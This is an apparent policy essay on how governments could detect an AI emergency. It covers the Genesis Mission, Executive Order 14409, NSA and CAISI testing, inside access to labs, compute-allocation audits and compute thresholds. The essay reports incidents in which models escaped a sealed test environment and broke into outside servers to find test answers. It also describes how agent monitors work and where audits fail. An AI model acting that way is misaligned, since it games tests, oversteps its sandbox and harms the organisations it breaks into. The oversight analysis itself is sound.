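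The new machines belong to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The Department of Energy says the goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Myshatyn (2026), in *Genesis Mission*, describes a platform that will connect the laboratories' supercomputers and instruments to AI systems trained on the laboratories' data and expertise. The mission would leave the government with computers and people used to training models on them, which it could use to detect an AI emergency, although none of this is designed for that purpose.

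It is unclear how much of the Genesis Mission's money is new. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes contributions from more than 15 agencies. Lockwood notes that the mission began without additional funding and understands that the $293 million announced in March was not new either. The administration then asked Congress for $1.2 billion for an Energy Department office of AI and quantum computing, which would help pay for supercomputers. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* reports that the House had so far signalled it would leave the money out. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* describes budget cuts at the agencies involved. At a hearing that AIP covered, Representative Deborah Ross complained that the administration had "fired world-class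 scientists".

### What a state learns by training models

Staff at a state laboratory can learn what finished models can do by testing them. If they also train their own models, they learn how method and budget determine the result, which is closer to what a developer knows before a model is finished.

Developers get this knowledge from series of small experiments. They train several models by the same method, each with more computing than the last, and record the pretraining loss of each one. They then fit a curve, often of the form:

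loss = E + A / C^b

Here C is the training compute, E is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, and A and b depend on the method. After estimating A, b and E from a handful of small runs, the developer can extend the curve to a much larger C. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that each used no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute.

State experts could use the same technique to check an insider's story. Suppose an engineer reports that a company has found a method that halves the compute a model needs. The experts would train one series of small models with the method and one without. If the first series needs half the compute to reach any given loss, and the advantage doesn't shrink as the models grow, the story is credible. If they see no advantage, the result is harder to interpret, since some methods work only in large models and the experts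 may have got a detail wrong. The experts also can't run this check unless the engineer can tell them what the method is.

Switzerland has shown that a small country can build a large language model from scratch. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, publishing its weights, its code and a full account of its training data. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By a standard rule of thumb, training compute is six times the product of these numbers, or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about 30% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out two and a half years earlier.

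The Apertus training run was cheap. An H100 working at 40% of its theoretical speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the training would take about 4.4 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that comes to $13 million, though failed experiments, salaries and idle machines would add to it. For this, Switzerland got a group of people who had trained a model on thousands of chips and could judge what a company was likely to achieve with a similar budget. But Apertus was well behind the best models of its time, and its builders can say much less about what happens at a hundred times the scale.

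Staying near the frontier would cost far more. Epoch AI puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. That is about 5% of the Pentagon's proposed 2026 budget, which IFP gives as $831 billion, but nearly half of Britain's annual defence spending. If the Genesis Mission spent all of its $5 billion on a data centre, it would get about 130 megawatts of capacity, a little over half that of Google's Omaha campus. The United States could pay for a frontier laboratory if it thought the need was great enough, but few other countries could do so alone.

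Pay is a second obstacle. IFP's estimates assume a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, while AI companies pay their leading researchers millions. A state laboratory that built frontier models would also be another developer, with dangerous models of its own and good reasons to hide them.

A state could spend less by staying some months behind the frontier, retraining the best open-weight models and studying how they work. This could keep its experts in practice for perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year. The state would learn little about the companies' unpublished methods, but its staff could ask much better questions about them.

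State programmes depend heavily on the companies. The Department of Energy's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) lists Lux as a partnership with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice as partnerships with Oracle and Nvidia. In 2025, OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists at the three weapons laboratories, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed agreements to support the Genesis Mission. These arrangements may be good for science, but they make the laboratories customers of the firms they might one day have to investigate.

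### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gives the NSA the leading role in judging how dangerous AI models are. The order required several agencies to create a classified process within 60 days for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It also required them to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross that threshold, after consulting other officials.

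The order pairs this with a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development would qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The order also states that this section does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

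| Part of the order | Does it need the developer's consent? |
| --- | --- |
| Writing the classified test | No |
| Testing a model that anyone can download | No |
| Testing a closed model that is on sale | No, but the filters stay on |
| Labelling a model "covered" | No |
| Judging a model still under development | Yes |
| Access for up to 30 days before release to partners | Yes |
| Choosing partners together | Yes |

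Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, objected to the label because companies can neither see nor contest the test behind it. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. He is right as a matter of law, and the government may not even tell a developer how its model did. In practice, though, the NSA can test only models it can reach, and before release it can usually reach a closed model only if the developer hands it over. The label also carries no obligations.

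An earlier draft had allowed 90 days of access. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, who had reportedly led the opposition, called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. Thirty days is enough for a state looking for signs of an emergency to run many tests, but not to carry out a long investigation.

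The timing of the access is a bigger weakness than its length. It depends on when the developer plans to let partners use the model, so the 30 days never begin if a company keeps the model for its own staff. The classified test also covers only hacking. The hypothetical company described earlier, with a secret model that automates AI research, could fully comply with the order without the NSA ever contacting it.

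In August the White House told developers that the voluntary programme does not cover open-weight models. On the same day, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted the whole world to adopt American open models. The NSA can still download and test such a model once it is released, but so can everyone else, and by then the government has lost up to a month in which it could have warned hospitals and banks or asked the developer to hold the weights back.

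### The NSA and "all the models"

"We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August. He didn't say which companies the agency was talking to, or whether any had shown it an unreleased system. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy inside a government network, or receiving a model for security tests. The company's control varies greatly among these arrangements. If the NSA uses Anthropic's service, Anthropic can cut off access. A copy on the NSA's own machines is closer to an open-weight model, although a contract may limit how the agency can use it.

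The NSA already uses versions of Mythos experimentally. Officials told the *New York Times* that the agency was using the model to test the defences of American military networks, and was finding out how well the model could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA probably learns more about a model's hacking ability this way than it could from any benchmark, since its staff can watch the model work on real targets they already understand.

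In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of the government's own export controls (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, but that dispute did not cause the loss. The administration later lifted the restrictions. The episode shows that a state can lose access to a closed model even when neither the developer nor the users intend it. The risk would be higher in an emergency, when the government and the company are most likely to be at odds.

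A White House directive from the same month required intelligence and defence agencies to buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one. This would keep the NSA supplied with AI tools, but it wouldn't replace lost evidence about a particular model, because access to GPT-5.6 reveals little about what Mythos can do.

### Who sees the findings

If the NSA learns what the strongest models can do and tells nobody, the public is no better informed than when only the companies knew. Critics of the June order fear that it will move the monopoly on this knowledge from companies to security agencies. The agencies would also have their own interests. An agency that breaks into foreign networks has a use for a model that is good at hacking, so it might hesitate to call that model too dangerous to exist.

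The NSA's handling of a flaw in Microsoft Windows is a precedent. The agency kept the flaw secret for years and used it for spying, putting its own work above the public's safety. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Within weeks, attackers had used the tool to lock computers in some 150 countries, including those of British hospitals.

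The dispute over publication began on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. CAISI could still test models and share results with other agencies. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Journal*, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A month earlier, CAISI had announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The Commerce Department then removed the announcement's details from its website without explanation.

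Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

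During the pause, CAISI still published reports in July on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. NIST also continues to publish on methods, and is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps its users. Outsiders could most easily have replaced the reports on Chinese models, since anyone can test an open-weight model. The missing reports are those on unreleased American models, where CAISI has access that outsiders lack.

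The framework is also secret. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the voluntary testing programme and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House then declined to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Outsiders can't tell how the programme works or whether it works well.

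The government has good reasons to keep part of this secret. Officials worried that people would use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and an attacker could learn from a detailed report which model to use and for what. The questions in an exam on nuclear weapons would reveal secrets. Developers could tune their models to score just below a published threshold. Even a bare statement that an unreleased model can break into power stations might encourage foreign spies to steal it.

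Most of these reasons for secrecy apply to the questions and the detailed results. They are weaker for conclusions about models already on sale, because customers will soon discover what those models can do. CAISI's private coding test, PortBench, shows that a government can publish scores and withhold the questions. Even when findings are classified, members of the congressional intelligence committees can see them, judges can examine them in private, and close allies can run their own tests. This scrutiny may be enough to justify a short emergency measure, but a long shutdown of a company would be harder to defend if the company, its customers and most of Congress had never seen the evidence.

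In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch its mistakes. As a middle course, Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint independent assessors from research centres that the government funds but outside organisations run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for income. Government agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which the order doesn't specify.

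Under the proposal, competent assessors outside the NSA would check its judgements, which would cause some delay. They would be independent of the AI companies but not of the Pentagon, which funds much of their work and includes the NSA. Their reports could also remain secret. UK AISI is more independent of the Pentagon because it answers to another government, and it publishes findings about American models. But it usually needs the developers' permission to see those models before release.

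## The case that only access inside the companies is enough

UK AISI needs permission because the models it most wants to see are on the developers' own computers. Some advocates conclude that states should seek access inside the companies, by law if necessary, instead of trying to work around them. They argue that signs of an emergency, such as a model speeding up AI research or evading its developer's monitoring, appear first in internal logs, training runs and the daily work of staff. MIRI, an institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, warns in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that unless the law requires disclosure, the government can't confidently know what capabilities a company is creating before it releases them.

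The hacking incidents of July 2026 support this view. On 21 July, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to a security test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The evidence was in Anthropic's records before anyone there looked for it, and no outsider could have run that search. According to The Next Web, Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that Brussels had learned of an escaped agent "from a corporate blog".

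METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the best available test of what inside access adds. Anthropic showed the team its records on pretraining and later training, its models' internal benchmark scores and its forecasts for a future model. METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as Mowshowitz recounts. From the benchmark scores, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's threshold depends partly on whether AI caused the acceleration, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

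Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, because people inside the companies had publicly warned about this for some time. But a government can hardly justify extraordinary action by citing the tone of a company's warnings.

Inside access can also reveal what a company leaves out of its public statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public wording was defensible, but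 an official who had only that wording would not have known how close Anthropic's estimate was to two.

Inspectors with full access could go further than METR did. They could run an unreleased model, including the helpful-only version, on private tests with as large a token budget as they liked. They could also follow a model through training, though no single curve would be enough. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve science problems, so an inspector who watched only the loss would miss what that stage added.

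### Anthropic's three measurements

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three figures that frontier developers could report: how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's aim of minimising "the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows".

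The first measurement uses a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels used for self-driving cars. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does all of it. At AL4, AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work"), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the procedure. Anthropic sampled its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and extracted about 15,000 tasks in model development. It sorted these into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

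By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous. A jump that large in six months is the kind of warning a state would want, and nothing visible from outside the company would have revealed it.

The second measurement covers two monitoring systems. One checks agents' actions before they happen and can block them. In August it blocked over 20,000 actions, about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions. The other reads transcripts of what agents have already done and flags around 100,000 a week for further checks. About 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

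Anthropic estimated that during one week in July, safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development, and AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training, so the 6% doesn't show how much effort goes into safety.

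These figures are far more informative than a chip count, but a state should be wary of them because Anthropic chose the method and the week, and Claude did the grading. Using Claude as the grader is a poor arrangement if the state is worried that a model may hide what it is doing. Human inspectors could regrade a few hundred tasks and read a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor did not flag.

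Anthropic seems to accept the need for outside checks. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the measurements. The plan is voluntary, so it counts as developer cooperation and would last only as long as Anthropic wanted.

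### Auditing how a company uses its chips

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a more systematic check called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. It is meant to let companies prove that they are slowing down, but the same records would help a state look for signs of an emergency. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out four steps.

First, the company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also includes the code and data, the agent that started the job, and any further jobs and agents that the job launched. An inspector could therefore trace a chain of AI agents launching other agents.

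Second, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and uses AI and human classifiers to sort the jobs, mainly by whether they help to make models more capable. Jobs that count include experiments on better methods, training runs, the production of training data and the internal use of models for any of these.

Third, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. In an invented example, research on capabilities takes 64% of the compute, customers 19%, other research 4%, filters against misuse 4%, and 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training. The company also describes perhaps 30 projects it classed as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

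Finally, an independent auditor checks the disclosure.

This would catch the change that satellites miss. If the secretive company imagined earlier moved half its chips from customers to its research model overnight, the next fortnight's disclosure would show it, as long as the company had not falsified its logs. Dean and Larsen expect companies to be tempted to cheat. They think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company could run work on computers outside the audit or mislabel capability research. They argue that extra measures could keep the error at about 6% even under significant pressure.

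An error of that size may be acceptable for checking a slowdown, but it could hide a substantial amount of AI-driven research. If research takes about 70% of a company's compute, roughly as in the invented example, and AI-driven work takes 12% of that research compute, as at Anthropic in July, then AI-driven research takes about 8% of all compute. If the 6% error also refers to all compute, it could conceal most of a project that size.

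### What the law compels so far

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can demand evaluations of general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover. The powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) explains that officials may also ask for technical records, examine how a model works and question staff. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office for this work. The office had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos.

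Whether these powers extend inside a laboratory is disputed. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. By October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and The Next Web noted that some lawyers thought the exemption covered such testing. At least for models it expects to reach the market, the Commission can answer with the view it took in its 2025 guidelines, that a model's life cycle begins with its main pretraining run. The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", although it isn't obvious that a failed attempt to keep a test sealed counts as that.

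The dispute may soon reach a decisive point. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on the first discussions in July, and on 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. If the lawyers are right, the law is weakest at the stage that matters most to advocates of inside access.

California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report to the state, but neither state sends inspectors. Besides the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use described earlier, California's SB 53 requires developers to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test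 designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer would have to report some of the most alarming things its logs could contain. New York allows 72 hours for incident reports, but its law does not take effect until January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most ambitious state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law.

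| Measure | What the government would get | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Records, evaluations, staff interviews | In force; research exemption disputed |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with a shorter deadline | Enacted; starts in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, third-party audits | Introduced in the House in July |
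| SAFE AI Act | Its own evaluators inside companies | Draft only |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Tests before release | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Reports from registered evaluators | Shown privately to lawmakers |

Executive Order 14409 compels nothing, and the federal bills differ mainly in who would get access inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft. In Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft's sponsors described safety plans, incident reports and third-party audits, with civil penalties for companies that fail to comply.

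The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's December review of the bills. Even if the act became law in January 2027, those measures would not begin until about July 2028. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the act on 19 November and were still seeking comments on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

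Anthropic's draft bill would rely on private evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found certain kinds of imminent danger would have to report them within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. If an assessment took as long as METR's, the warning could come months after the evidence first appeared. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

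MIRI criticises the Hawley-Blumenthal bill for requiring no disclosure before a company starts training a model or uses one internally. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking Senate leaders to require independent examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. Senators were then considering a lighter power that would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

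### What inspectors could still miss

An inspector can read only what the company has recorded and is willing to hand over. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers worked from redacted and unredacted drafts and other material that Anthropic had given them. They acknowledged that their methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. Lorica notes that even in 2026, METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. A law could require such access and punish lying, which would help a good deal. But inspectors still couldn't read logs that the company never kept, and a company that expects inspections may start keeping fewer logs.

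Complete records might not settle the matter either. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it. Cotra, who works at METR, read the public part of the assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic held that it might do so imminently. Inside access usefully narrowed that disagreement to a few months, but a state would still have to decide whose judgement to accept.

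Foreign laboratories are a bigger gap. The EU's rules cover Chinese companies such as DeepSeek if they offer their models in Europe, but the Commission can't send officials to Hangzhou to search a server. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Commission can at most fine it and shut it out of the European market. A laboratory that sells nothing in Europe has no reason to answer. An American law would have the same limits, so both governments would still depend on satellites, downloaded models and spies for evidence about Chinese AI.

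Evaluators who work inside a company for years may also grow close to it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners at the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis, and a review it commissioned afterwards found that they had been too deferential. The US nuclear regulator limits its resident inspectors to about seven years at one plant for this reason. AI evaluators would probably need to move on much sooner, and each replacement would have to learn the company's systems when even a few weeks' delay matters. Many would also know that the company could later offer them jobs at several times their government salary. Tech Policy Press raised a related objection to a White House plan to vet models, arguing that a working group can't be independent if the companies under review help to design it. Government evaluators would be more likely to stay independent than private ones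 whom the developers pay.

An inspector needs outside evidence to know when to ask a company for information and whether the answer is true. An auditor who checks a company's logs has to know how many chips the company controls, and the company could leave some out. Chipmakers' sales records and cloud companies' bills would expose a large omission, but satellite estimates are too rough to reveal that a company had hidden a tenth of its capacity. Employees could say which logs are incomplete. Tests of released models could also help, because a company's internal records would be suspect if they showed weaker hacking ability than its public product.

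The July incidents do not show whether Europe's new powers can work without such evidence, because both companies had disclosed the break-ins before the powers took effect on 2 August. The Commission therefore already knew whom to ask and what to ask about.

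## Does computing power still show how capable a model is?

Chip counts are more useful to a state if the models that take the most computing power to train are also the most capable. This was roughly true in the early 2020s. Researchers found that pretraining loss falls predictably as training compute rises, a pattern they call a scaling law. Models with lower loss also tended to do better at most tasks. Legislators could therefore use compute as a stand-in for capabilities that nobody yet knew how to measure.

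In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to notify the US government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to share their safety test results. The EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, but California and New York have since written the 10^26 threshold into their own laws. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The European threshold therefore covered the best models of the time, while the American one was about five times the amount used for GPT-4.

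Heim and Koessler defended these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), while the American order was still in force. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud company can verify it without seeing the model. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will normally get a weaker model. Heim and Koessler wanted thresholds used only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve proper testing. They knew that better methods would weaken the link between compute and capability, but thought this might happen gradually. They also advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because later stages usually added about 1% to the total.

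### How many chips 10^26 operations take

Anyone can convert a threshold into a number of chips:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. In practice it achieves only a share of that speed, called its utilisation, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so doing 10^26 operations in that time takes about 32,000 chips. At 1.2 kilowatts each, including a share of the server's power, they draw roughly 38 megawatts. Renting them for the 90 days at $3 an hour each would cost about $210 million.

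That is small compared with the sites that satellite analysts study. The three finished buildings at Google's Omaha campus have about six times as much power, and together could do 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Even Huawei's Horinger campus could do that many in about five weeks if all its chips worked on one model at 40% utilisation.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. A developer who took a year would need only about 8,000 chips and 10 MW. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles an H100's speed, which halves the number of chips needed, while a utilisation of 20% doubles the number needed. But nearly any reasonable combination of assumptions gives a figure under 100 MW, and Epoch AI's analysts say they could be missing many data centres below that size.

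### What Anthropic disclosed

When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If that growth had continued from GPT-4, the largest runs would have passed 10^27 operations by early 2026. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves, revealing three very strong internal models") reports that Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations, even without limiting the speed of its research.

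Chip counts help explain why outsiders guessed too high. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic probably had over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In 90 days, at 40% utilisation, those could do about 3 × 10^27 operations, more than thirty times what most of the year's Claude models needed. The chip count gave a correct but very loose upper limit, because most of the chips were doing other things.

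The disclosure exposed a weakness in legal thresholds based on training compute. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) ("AI can get stronger without piling up chips; Anthropic reveals that algorithms are the key to Claude's progress") points out that some very capable models could fall below that threshold and escape the law. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June. Sam McCandlish, another of its co-founders, expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10^26 FLOPs of training compute") reports that he also argued that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging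 Face break-in outside regulation. That claim is harder to check, because the models involved were OpenAI's and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data.

The news also worried people who want an international agreement to slow AI down. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN noted that Anthropic's totals include the later stages of training as well as pretraining. One proposed agreement, Plan A, would have let companies publish their methods, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to use them. If 10^26 operations are enough to use those methods, inspectors would have to watch far more clusters.

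Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, was less pessimistic. He argued that "most" of the year's Claude models leaves room for the strongest, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 operations. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26, and methods discovered since then cut the requirement by a factor of three, a rival with those methods would still need 10^26 to match it. Those figures are guesses, and such guesses are very uncertain. After the disclosure, Nesov halved his estimate of the chips behind an earlier Claude model, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

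### Loss has stopped tracking compute

Kaplan regards pretraining loss as a much better guide to a model's capabilities than total training compute. To calculate it, a developer runs the model on text it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so better predictions mean a lower loss. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-4o's loss was 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 0.761. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4o assigned the right token a probability of about 40% on (geometric) average, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%.

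OpenAI's chief scientist published these figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. METR's range for this speed-up is four to ten times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

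Steady growth in compute can't produce such a curve, because under a scaling law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, each year's fall in loss is smaller than the last. Either OpenAI suddenly put far more compute into pretraining or its methods improved, and gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suspects both. On this reading, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then in 2026 applied two years of delayed research and a stock of unused compute at about the same time.

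Anthropic's figures give this some support. Its loss, measured on different text, fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. By September it reached 0.237 for Fable 5.2, a rate of about 0.03 a year. The decline sped up, but far less than OpenAI's did, as one would expect if OpenAI was partly catching up. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

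Chip counts were a poor guide to OpenAI's pretraining progress. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. But Mowshowitz points out that its models' pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply within months.

OpenAI's models did improve greatly in those years, mainly through reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. The table uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The two companies measured loss on different text, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company.

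| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also highlights this comparison. GPT-4.5 is even harder to reconcile with using computing power to measure capability. It was a larger model with a lower loss, but it scored 12 points below o3. A regulator who had capped either pretraining compute or loss would probably have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

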